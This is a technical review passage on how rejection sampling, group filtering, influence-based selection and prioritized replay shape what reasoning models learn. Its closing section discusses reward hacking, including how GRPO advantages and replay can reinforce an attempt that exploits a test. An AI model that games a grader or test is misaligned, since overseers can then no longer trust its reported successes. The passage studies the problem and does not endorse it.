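In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the name RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) for rejection sampling repeated in rounds, each of which can start from the updated model. The software keeps the highest-reward attempts at each problem, which are normally the correct ones. In their experiments, a round had 1,024 mathematics problems with four attempts each, so a model that got 40% of attempts right would produce about 1,640 training examples from 4,096 attempts.

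For earlier versions of the idea, Xiong and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Anthony, Tian and Barber on deep learning with tree search, and STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. STaR restarted training from the original pretrained model in every round and generated only one attempt per problem, always choosing the most likely token. For difficult problems, it put the answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues applied sampling and filtering to mathematics in a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and Dong and colleagues published RAFT.

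The number of attempts per problem and whether the prompt contains the answer both affect what a model can learn. Sampling several attempts allows a further choice among the correct ones, which is impossible with only one attempt. When the prompt contains the answer, a correct result is weak evidence that the reasoning could have found the answer without being given it.

### What wrong attempts contribute

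*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that RAFT amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, so Xiong and colleagues could compare it directly with GRPO. They trained two models on problems from a pool of about 860,000, then averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per test problem.

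| Method | Trains on wrong attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes, in mixed groups only | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. It came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct attempts.

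RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so a low-entropy model writes nearly the same thing each time. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the resulting loss of exploration. In support, they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability per update. Entropy then held steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

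The update rule suggests one reason for the fall in entropy. When all four attempts at an easy problem are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but RAFT trains on all four. One small training step on a fair sample of a model's own output changes nothing on average, but with only four attempts, the phrasings that happened to turn up become more likely and the others less so. Over hundreds of rounds, these chance changes can reduce variety, much as a small animal population loses genetic variants by chance. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment recorded the fall in entropy but did not identify its cause.

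In their comparison of training on successes alone with training on failures alone, Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy on held-out problems. Training on failures alone kept entropy close to the untrained model's level, training on successes alone reduced it quickly, and GRPO fell in between. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer either directly or after long "thinking". They trained it in the direct mode to see which method would bring out the ability it already showed in the thinking mode.

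Training on failures alone reached 94.0% on the MATH test set and GRPO reached 93.9%, close to the thinking mode's 94.5%. Training on successes alone brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on two benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewarding successes strengthens whatever behaviour already dominates. This fits the lock-in models described earlier, although the evidence here is accuracy rather than a count of reasoning styles.

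Wrong attempts also contain material worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 responses with wrong final answers, taken from a public set of DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The fine-tuned model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024, and fell only 5–10% short of a model trained on the same number of correct responses. Manual inspection showed that long reasoning often includes reflection and alternative approaches, even when the final answer is wrong. Much of what such fine-tuning teaches may therefore be a way of working, which filtering for correctness barely affects.

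*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds failed attempts back into the training data. The training texts contain one or more wrong attempts from a separate teacher model, each followed by a fixed prompt to reflect, and end with a correct attempt. With 15,000 examples, LLaMA3-8B averaged 34.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for ordinary rejection sampling on the same correct solutions.

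They also measured answer length. Holding the number of errors per example at about 1.13, they compared training on varied errors with training on errors that all led to the teacher's most frequent wrong answer. On MATH problems, the model trained on varied errors wrote 1,056 tokens on average and scored 43.2%, while the one trained on the repeated wrong answer wrote 1,603 tokens and scored 40.7%. The failures a developer keeps can therefore change how long a model's answers are.

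### The filter inside GRPO

Plain Reinforce did worse than GRPO in the table above, and Xiong and colleagues investigated why by changing one thing at a time on the LLaMA model. When all the attempts at a problem fail, Reinforce lowers the probability of every one, while GRPO gives them zero advantage and so ignores the group. Removing all-wrong groups from Reinforce produced the largest gain in training reward, and removing all-correct groups did little. Removing both kinds gave Reinforce-Rej, which matched GRPO, and also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO does better than Reinforce mostly because of this built-in filtering.

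Another variant they tried complicates this explanation. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward in Reinforce, without explicitly removing any groups. In an all-wrong group, every reward is −1 and so is the mean, so the subtraction leaves zero and the group drops out anyway. If dropping these groups were enough, this variant should have improved too, but its reward did not rise and the model drifted further from its starting point. The two variants also weight mixed groups differently. When one attempt in four succeeds, Reinforce-Rej gives the success +1 and each failure −1, while mean subtraction gives them +1.5 and −0.5. The experiment is good evidence that all-wrong groups hurt plain Reinforce, but weaker evidence that GRPO works because it removes them.

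All-wrong groups were probably much rarer in Zhu and colleagues' experiment than in the LLaMA experiment, which may explain why training only on failures worked well there even though such groups do harm. Before training, the LLaMA model solved 13.1% of test problems, and at that rate four independent attempts all fail 57% of the time. Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model and made eight attempts at each MATH problem. Xiong and colleagues found that this model solved 41.3% of a subset of MATH, so eight attempts at a typical problem would all fail about 1% of the time. Neither study tested this explanation.

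### Dropping groups with identical rewards

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of attempts that are all correct or all wrong with mixed groups. This becomes more necessary as training continues, because the share of problems that the model solves every time keeps rising.

The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 512 problems per batch and 16 attempts per problem, and added their techniques to GRPO one after another. The other techniques raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. This was the largest gain from a single addition, but a different order might have divided the gains differently. The developers report accuracy over the course of training for dynamic sampling, while their plots of entropy and response length cover other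 techniques.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, but ordinary GRPO has the same bias. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group only 15% of the time, while one it solves half the time almost always does. A uniform group takes up space in the batch but adds nothing to the GRPO update. Replacing it with a mixed group makes the average update larger and less noisy, and leaves the relative influence of different problems essentially unchanged. (DAPO has no KL penalty, which would otherwise act on uniform groups too.) Dynamic sampling should therefore strengthen much the same habits as GRPO, in fewer steps. *Reinforce-Ada* changes the balance between problems by varying the number of attempts, so that hard problems have more chances to produce a success.

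*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies the advantage of rare correct attempts. GRPO already gives a single correct attempt among 16 an advantage of +3.87. Amplifying that advantage makes the update depend even more on one text, including any quirks it has.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling improved the training objective but not task accuracy, and required considerably more generation. The filter it describes can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave the inferior ones, whereas DAPO keeps or discards whole groups of responses, so the result may not apply to the original method.

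### Keeping the attempts that differ most

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that a graphics processor can generate many more attempts at once than it can train on. The time to generate each token fell 21-fold as the number of parallel attempts rose from 8 to 512, but updating the model on more than 32 ran out of memory. Their method, PODS, therefore generates many attempts but trains only on the subset with the greatest variance in reward.

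The subset with the highest reward variance is easy to find because, as Xu and colleagues prove, it always consists of some number of the highest rewards and some number of the lowest. If a kept reward lies closer to the average than an unused one on the same side, swapping them cannot reduce the variance. The software therefore sorts the rewards and tries each possible split between high and low. When attempts are scored only as right or wrong, it keeps equal numbers of each, or as close to equal as the group allows.

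The rule can affect habits when the reward has more than one part. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and tidy formatting earns another 0.2, and a group of eight contains two attempts for each of the four combinations of correct or incorrect and tidy or untidy. The software has to keep four. Keeping the two attempts with the highest reward and the two with the lowest gives a variance of 0.36, while any other split between the top and bottom of the ranking gives at most 0.25.

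| Attempt | Reward | Advantage in the full group | Advantage after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tidy | 1.2 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Correct, untidy | 1.0 | +0.78 | dropped |
| Wrong, tidy | 0.2 | −0.78 | dropped |
| Wrong, untidy | 0 | −1.18 | −1 |

In the full group, correct attempts average 1.96 more than wrong ones, and tidy attempts average 0.39 more than untidy ones, which matches the five-to-one ratio the designer chose. Selection drops every attempt that is correct but untidy or wrong but tidy. Those were the only attempts that separated correctness from tidiness, so the update now pushes equally hard toward both. This follows from the arithmetic, but a training run would be needed to find out how much it changes a real model.

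Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. It reached GRPO's best test accuracy at least 1.7 times faster than GRPO did. Keeping only the highest-reward attempts, by contrast, can significantly degrade performance, which again suggests that the failed attempts matter.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CPPO*, prune the attempts with the smallest absolute advantage. They report training up to 7.98 times faster on the school-level benchmark GSM8K, with accuracy preserved or improved. With right-or-wrong rewards, the more common outcome in a group has the smaller absolute advantage, so pruning removes successes first on easy problems and failures first on hard ones. The model therefore learns mainly from its mistakes on easy problems and from its successes on hard ones, which could affect variety differently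 in each case.

Speed figures like these are hard to compare. Gholipour and colleagues found that only 12 of the 80 methods they surveyed were reported both to make generation less compute-intensive and to need less of it for the same learning.

### Keeping attempts that agree with a validation set

A different approach estimates what each attempt would do to the model before deciding whether to use it. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, call their version I-PPO, after PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a second network. They take a validation set of problems with solutions that people prefer, and compute the gradient that would make those solutions more likely. For each rollout they compute the gradient of its own training loss, and then take the dot product:

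score = g_rollout · g_validation

A positive score means a small training step on a rollout would also improve the model's fit to the validation solutions. The software discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

The experiments covered five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. I-PPO improved significantly on the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. On GSM8K, for example, LLaMA-3-8B's individual answers were correct 68.26% of the time with I-PPO and 55.69% with ordinary PPO. The error margins come from running each trained model five times, so they may not capture how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Discarding half the rollouts at random did worse than I-PPO, so a smaller batch does not explain the gain.

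Shu and colleagues also examined what the filter removes. They sorted the mathematics rollouts with correct answers into sound reasoning and three kinds of unsound reasoning: coherent but mistaken logic, nonsense, and skipped steps. GPT-4o labelled them, and its labels matched human judgement on 93 of 100 samples. Unsound reasoning was more common among the discarded rollouts, though the kept ones contained some too. In a separate text analysis, kept rollouts tended to spell out arithmetic step by step, while discarded ones more often had shortcuts, inconsistent logic or repetition.

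By the covariance argument, such a filter should make the trained model more explicit. But these counts describe only the training data, not the trained model's answers. The validation gradient also depends on both the wording and the logic of the reference solutions, so a rollout may score well partly because its style resembles theirs.

*Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training on human preferences, where the goal is itself a disposition. Its method, InfOES, uses only eight validation prompts, which represent either harmlessness or helpfulness. The model answers them, a reward model scores the answers, and the scores are used to compute a gradient that points toward better scores. In each round, InfOES drops the 15% of rollouts that agree least with that gradient.

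Across two models, three algorithms, three prompt sets and both goals, the test score rose in 34 of 36 comparisons, and training needed about 20% fewer steps to match the best ordinary result. In a further experiment, training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on only the least influential quarter of rollouts lowered its score from −3.08 to −4.49. Training on a random quarter gave −2.04, and training on the most influential quarter gave −1.76.

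Two of their examples show how the filter works when the goal is harmlessness. It gave a negative score to an attempt at an algebra problem, which is unrelated to that goal, and to a kind, sensible reply to a request for help humiliating someone, which the reward model had wrongly marked down. Dropping rollouts like the reply corrects a faulty reward, but dropping ones like the algebra attempt could weaken the model's mathematical skill, and the harmlessness score would not show the loss. That score measures a disposition on test prompts, but it comes from the same reward model that guided training, so the reward model's errors can affect both the training and the score.

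### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A solution can pass an answer check by luck, even if its reasoning is wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) gives the example of a puzzle about finding a counterfeit among four coins that weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model's solution begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if all the coins were genuine. Every later deduction fails, but the final answer, two weighings, is correct.

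They express the problem in a formula. Let α be the probability that the reasoning is valid, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

On a four-option test, invalid reasoning that amounts to guessing reaches the correct answer a quarter of the time (ε = 0.25). A model that reasons validly half the time then scores 62.5%, and a fifth of its correct answers are lucky. Rejection sampling would keep these too. Among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 26.28% of the correct responses had flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude.

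The PROF filter uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. PROF averages the step scores and penalises solutions with only one step or too many. It then ranks correct and incorrect attempts separately, and keeps the correct ones with the best-rated steps. One variant keeps the incorrect attempts with the worst-rated steps, and another picks incorrect attempts at random. The reward still depends only on the answer check.

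Discarding the lower-ranked half of the correct responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50% on average, so the ranking is informative but weak. By these figures, the flawed share of the correct responses falls from 26% before the discard to about 18% after it.

With the better variant of PROF, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% with GRPO. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the variant that picked wrong attempts at random beat GRPO by 1.8 points, while the variant that also filtered wrong attempts by their steps fell 0.9 points below it. Wrong attempts often contain several correct steps, which makes them harder to rank.

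Ye and colleagues then audited the trained models, which few studies of selection do. Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the GRPO model's correct answers to test problems and 6% of the PROF model's. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.1 points, too large to be confident that the models differ. The GRPO figure is far below the untrained model's 26%. The audits of the trained and untrained models may not have used the same problems, but the comparison gives no sign that rewarding answers alone made flawed reasoning more common here.

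They also tried adding the step scores to the reward directly. Entropy collapsed, and the responses grew longer and more repetitive because extra steps raised the average score. Accuracy fell below GRPO's. Filtering limits this effect because a rule that keeps half the correct attempts can at most double the weight of any one of them. It still favours whatever the process model scores highly.

### Reasoning filters in developers' pipelines

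When DeepSeek built the fine-tuning data for R1, it kept only correct attempts and, for readability, removed reasoning that mixed languages, ran to long paragraphs or contained blocks of code. The language filter and the extra reward for consistent language described earlier both discourage mixing languages, so comparing the finished models cannot separate their effects.

Tencent used a stricter filter for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision and language model for robots and other physical agents. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four attempts per question. Each attempt had to pass the same answer check as in reinforcement learning. A language model then judged whether its reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on the image. Tencent also favoured questions on which the retained attempts agreed, because agreement suggested that the answer was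 not a lucky guess. About a million examples remained.

The agreement filter favours groups of unanimous attempts, which dynamic sampling discards. These attempts still contribute to training because fine-tuning has no baseline. However, the filter over-represents easy questions. If all four attempts must be correct, a question the model solves 90% of the time passes 66% of the time, while one it solves half the time passes only 6% of the time.

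As in STaR, the developers then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the selected attempts. They wanted to avoid carrying over the narrow range of behaviour that reinforcement learning had produced. The final model averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, 8.4 points above a predecessor, but it also had new data and a new architecture, so the gain can't be credited to the filters alone.

### Which habits the studies measured

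Apart from accuracy and speed, the experiments on correctness filters measured these aspects of behaviour:

| Study | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Entropy; drift from the starting model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Entropy; variety of correct solutions, through pass@k |
| Deng and colleagues | Length of test answers |
| Shu and colleagues | Flawed reasoning and explicit steps, in training rollouts only |
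| Gong and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness, as scored by the reward model |
| Ye and colleagues | Flawed reasoning in correct test answers; entropy and length during training |

The list does not include hedging, tone or sycophancy. A correctness filter's effect on these habits is still inferred from how often they accompany correct answers.

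## Reusing past attempts by priority

The filters described so far decide whether an attempt enters a single update. The software normally discards it afterwards, although generating attempts takes up much of the training time. Replay methods instead store past problems or attempts in a *replay buffer* and train on them again. A priority score sets how often each one is reused. An attempt that is reused four times has several times its original influence, so the score works as a selection weight.

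### Priorities in earlier reinforcement learning

Schaul and colleagues introduced the technique in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), before language models learned this way. Their buffer holds *transitions*, each of which records one situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. The system also maintains an estimate V of the future reward available from any situation. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how far one step departed from that estimate:

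δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, and γ discounts later rewards. Ideally, the priority would be the amount the system can still learn from a transition, but nobody can observe that directly. Schaul and colleagues used the size of the error instead, reasoning that the system learns more from surprising transitions. New transitions have no known error yet, so they enter at the highest priority, which guarantees that the system trains on each one at least once.

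Always replaying the largest errors would reduce the diversity of the data, as *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) explains. The software therefore draws transitions at random, with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant. Setting α to 0 ignores the priorities, and setting it to 1 follows them in full. If three transitions have priorities 4, 1 and 1, then α = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

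Drawing some transitions more often biases what the system learns. To compensate, the software multiplies each update by (1 / (N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. With β = 1, the first transition in the example is drawn twice as often as each of the others but counts half as much each time, so all three have equal influence on average. Full correction therefore removes the covariance between a habit and the sampling weight, but it doesn't remove any bias in the buffer's contents.

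Fatemi (2026) recounts in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* that prioritized replay raised the median normalized score on 49 Atari games from 48% to 106% and improved results in 41 of them. Fatemi also cites later work in which uniform replay sometimes did better.

### Returning to problems

Language models usually receive one reward for a whole attempt, so methods for training them assign priorities to problems or to complete rollouts. When a method revisits a problem, the current model generates new attempts, so only the mix of problems changes. Reusing a stored rollout saves the compute needed to generate a new one, but it trains the model on text that an older version generated.

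Fatemi's method returns to problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and the advantage is simply the reward minus p, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p). Fatemi uses this as the priority:

| Success rate | Priority | Relative to a 50% problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.015 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% |

The derivation and Fatemi's experiments both leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with both successes and failures, so it no longer depends on the success rate. The sum of absolute advantages still peaks at a 50% success rate, but less sharply. At a 10% success rate, it is 60% of the peak.

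At each step, the software takes the problems with the highest scores, generates new attempts, and recalculates their scores. Unseen problems start at 0.2. With eight attempts per problem, those with three to five successes score above 0.2 and are chosen before unseen ones.

Problems that the model always solves or always fails have a priority of zero, so they would otherwise never return. Fatemi moves them into two separate pools and retests a few at intervals. If the model begins to fail on a solved problem, or to succeed on an unsolved one, the problem rejoins the main list. Retesting solved problems is meant to detect whether the model has forgotten how to solve them.

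In a small experiment, Fatemi trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 250 steps on 1,000 mathematics problems. Prioritized selection almost always did better than random selection on the MATH-500 and AIME 2024 benchmarks. But more than 600 problems were never selected, and in slightly longer runs performance fluctuated and seemed to level off. No problem reached the solved pool, so the experiment did not test the safeguard against forgetting.

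In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a cruder safeguard. Every 25 steps they put 10% of the solved questions back into training, whether or not the model had begun to fail on them. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 45.3%. Fatemi's version resumes training on a problem only after the model fails a retest, so it should waste less of each batch.

They also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard questions, which averaged 41.1%, 42.3% and 41.6% respectively. A model trained on all the questions averaged 45.3%, though it also had more questions per update, which may explain part of its lead. Even so, the results give little reason to train on medium questions alone.

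### Why stored attempts go stale

Stored rollouts are off-policy. The exact correction is *importance weighting*, which applies GRPO's ratio of new to old probability to the whole rollout, so a rollout that the model is now half as likely to write counts half as much.

For long texts these weights become erratic, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.5% more likely, the rollout's weight is about 147. If each becomes 0.5% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A few rollouts then dominate the average. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loss through the effective sample size, the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate:

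ESS = n / (1 + Var(ρ)) ≤ n · e^(−KL)

Here n is the number of stored rollouts, ρ is the importance weight, and KL is the divergence of the current model from the old one. At a divergence of 0.69 nats, stored rollouts are worth at most half as many fresh ones, and at 2.3 nats, they are worth at most a tenth as many.

Most methods, such as GRPO, avoid these extremes by clipping a separate ratio for each token. This keeps any single token from dominating the update, but some bias remains. Limiting the age of reused attempts offers further protection.

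### Replaying stored successes

ExGRPO stores the correct attempts at questions that the model solves in some, but not all, of its eight attempts. If the model later solves a question every time, ExGRPO stops replaying it. When ExGRPO replays a question, it uses the stored attempt with the lowest average entropy under the current model. Zhan and colleagues chose this rule after a larger model judged the reasoning behind correct answers, and they found that sound reasoning had lower entropy on average than flawed reasoning.

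Replay starts only once the model gets more than 35% of a batch's attempts right, because early successes are more often lucky. From then on, half the questions in each update come from the buffer. Each of these questions has one old attempt and seven new ones, so one attempt in sixteen is old.

The method also limits how much those old rollouts change the model. Zhan and colleagues prove that exact importance weights would make replay unbiased, but they replace the weight w with w / (w + 0.1). The derivative of this expression determines the size of each token's update. If a token's probability has not changed since the attempt, the update is about 8% of what it would be in a fresh rollout. If the probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the update is 25%. Replay therefore has a small effect, which is strongest on wording that has become less likely. Without this adjustment, average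 accuracy fell to 41.2%, below the 45.3% of ordinary training without replay.

The full method reached 48.3% on the same 7-billion-parameter model and gained 2.7 to 5.3 points on four others. Comparisons between its variants are less reliable. The software samples questions more often when their success rates are near 50%, but the bell curve it uses for weighting is so wide that questions with one success in eight are drawn 93% as often as those with four. Widening the curve further raises this figure only to 97%, yet average accuracy fell by about two points. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to lower accuracy that much. Differences of this size may be chance variation between runs, including the drop of about two points from choosing the highest-entropy success instead of the lowest.

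### Priority by advantage and by age

In GRPO, the size of a rollout's advantage plays much the same part as the TD error in older systems. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the priority, with α = 0.5. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the success is replayed about 2.6 times as often as each failure. The upward push on the success equals the combined downward push on the failures in the original update, but is on average 2.6 times as large in the replayed part. If seven attempts succeed and one fails, replay instead pushes the failure down more than it pushes the successes up.

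Yoo and colleagues deliberately leave this bias uncorrected because their buffer is meant to emphasise rare outcomes. To control staleness, they delete rollouts after 10 training steps and add old rollouts to a full batch of fresh ones instead of drawing both from a shared pool.

They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with three runs of each method, and averaged results over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 points over GRPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the accuracy gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the new method (2.25 points), but pass@k rose more clearly, from 42.0% to 48.9%. The same model did worse with a shared pool than with no replay. A single run with 8 billion parameters showed no gain.

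Raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%. Even with the 60-step limit, clipping affected the ratios of only 0.88% of replayed tokens and 0.06% of fresh ones, so a low clipping rate is poor evidence that old data is harmless.

Yoo and colleagues also found that correct answers on the test problems were much shorter than incorrect ones under both GRPO and replay, but that replay narrowed the gap. At 4 billion parameters, the average correct answer was 12% as long as the average incorrect one under GRPO, and 15% under replay. Correct answers were longer under replay than under GRPO, and incorrect ones were shorter. Yoo and colleagues conjecture that replay reinforces rare successes on hard problems, which tend to be long, and suppresses rare failures on easy ones. But the average correct answer would also lengthen if the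 model solved more hard problems, even if its style on each problem stayed the same. Comparing lengths problem by problem would help separate these explanations.

Ma and colleagues reduce a rollout's priority gradually:

pᵢ = |rᵢ| · e^(−age/τ)

With their usual setting of τ = 500, the priority halves about every 347 steps. (The software also adds a small constant to |rᵢ|, so that no rollout starts at zero.) They compared this rule with ordinary prioritized replay and with training on fresh data alone. These are the best scores that each method reached during training on four of their seven main tasks:

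| Task | Fresh data only | Replay without age decay | Replay with age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| AIME mathematics | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Sokoban, easier version (score from −1 to 3) | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Geometry from diagrams | 47.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |

Replay without age decay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks. The right rate of decay depends on the task. A setting of τ = 1,500 failed completely on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but worked on another game. Replay made little difference on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which the model could already almost solve.

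If failures earn a reward of 0, this priority rule gives them a priority close to zero, so the replayed data consists almost entirely of successes. Training on this data then resembles rejection sampling, which tends to reduce variety, and the scores do not show this side effect.

### Narrowing and how to counter it

*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence that replay narrows a model's output. When all five attempts at a problem fail, the method generates 20 more with extra randomness and keeps only the successes from this second round. It stores every kept attempt with an absolute advantage above 1 in a buffer, which it replays every five steps. On a geometry benchmark, it scored 55.2%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO.

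Larger buffers led to lower entropy because replay repeatedly reinforces the low-probability tokens in rare successes. Making these tokens somewhat more likely spreads probability over more options, but doing so repeatedly eventually makes them the dominant choice. Wang and colleagues want this effect because, without replay, the extra successes left training unstable and accuracy fell below GRPO's. Their entropy measurements do not show whether the model lost whole solution methods or only variations in wording.

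*DyJR* (2026) uses old successes for the opposite purpose. Its buffer holds successes from the last eight training steps, but they earn no further reward. Instead, the software compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If u is the first divided by the second, the penalty is

f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)

This formula comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. The penalty is zero if the probability has not changed, 0.08 if it has halved, 0.43 if it has fallen to a tenth, and 0.17 if it has doubled. A stored success therefore keeps its probability, whereas replaying it with a reward would raise the probability each time.

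The study tested this on 50 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem from each model. A language model grouped the solutions by mathematical strategy, ignoring differences in wording. The untrained model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems, the model trained with GRPO on 12%, and the one trained with DyJR on 58%. Average accuracy over six benchmarks and three runs was 29.8% with GRPO, 32.6% with ExGRPO and 34.1% with DyJR.

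This is a measured disposition that accuracy would not reveal. The count includes coherent but incorrect strategies, so some of the untrained model's variety may not have been useful. The comparison of strategies shows that DyJR preserves more variety than training without replay. It leaves out ExGRPO and other methods that reward old successes, so it doesn't show that those methods reduce variety more.

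### What repetition does to habits

Suppose 20% of a model's fresh successes include some habit, but 50% of the replayed ones do, because attempts with the habit tend to get high priority. If replay supplies half the weight in an update, 35% of the training signal comes from attempts with the habit. As the model learns the habit, it writes more attempts that contain it, which then enter the buffer.

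The size of this effect depends on how often the same text can be reused. Yoo and colleagues' software draws one old rollout for every two fresh ones, so a rollout is reused 0.5 times on average before the age limit removes it. ExGRPO has no age limit, so it can reuse a stored success until the model solves that question in every attempt, and its selection rule may favour the same text each time. Training on a text usually makes the model more certain of its wording, which lowers the text's entropy and makes the rule more likely to select it again as the lowest-entropy text. This feedback is an inference from the rule, and the reduced weight on old rollouts should make the feedback weaker.

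Zhan and colleagues found that their models sometimes added unnecessary blocks of code to mathematical solutions. They believe replay can spread this habit, and they call the spread a snowball effect. On medium-difficulty questions, solutions with code had an average entropy of 0.14, compared with 0.07 for those without. A judge found the reasoning sound in 54.5% of the solutions with code and 64.7% of the others. Preferring low-entropy solutions should therefore keep many of those with code out of training.

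However, these figures come from the preliminary training runs, without replay. They show that code, high entropy and unsound reasoning occur together. Showing that replay spreads the habit would require counting code blocks in the answers of models trained with and without replay. The same filter would also remove any useful habit that raises entropy, such as trying an unusual approach.

### Training at the edge of competence

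Priorities also affect the difficulty of the problems a model trains on. *We need to RL less*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that excessive difficulty causes much of the reward hacking in recent models. Developers favour tasks at the "edge of competence", which a model usually fails on a single attempt but passes within 64 attempts. The essay argues that such tasks leave a model no slack to care about anything except what the grader rewards. It recommends training on tasks that the model passes in about four tries.

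The essay draws on *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* by 1a3orn, who calls its explanations speculative. 1a3orn cites Anthropic research on an internal state resembling desperation, which becomes active as tests keep failing and is connected to hacking. If hard training tasks often produce this state, even successful attempts may contain it, and training would then reinforce the behavior it leads to.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a simpler route that needs no such state. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight exploits the test. If the other seven fail, the exploit gets an advantage of +2.65. If four of the others solve the problem honestly, it gets only +0.77. Replay by advantage widens this difference, because with α = 0.5 it would also replay the first exploit 1.8 times as often as the second.

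The two kinds of priority may therefore have opposite effects. Fatemi's rule gives a problem with a 25% success rate about 13 times the priority of one with a 1.5% rate, so it already partly applies the essay's remedy. Replay by advantage gives extra weight to rare successes on hard problems, including any that come from hacking. Neither Fatemi nor Yoo and colleagues measured reward hacking, so the opposite effects are an inference.

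A commenter on the essay asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with success rates of about 25% and 1.5%. In the commenter's hypothetical case, each hard task adds ten times as much capability as an easy one but a hundred times as much misalignment. A developer could then use ten times as many easy tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. Testing this would require comparing models of equal capability.

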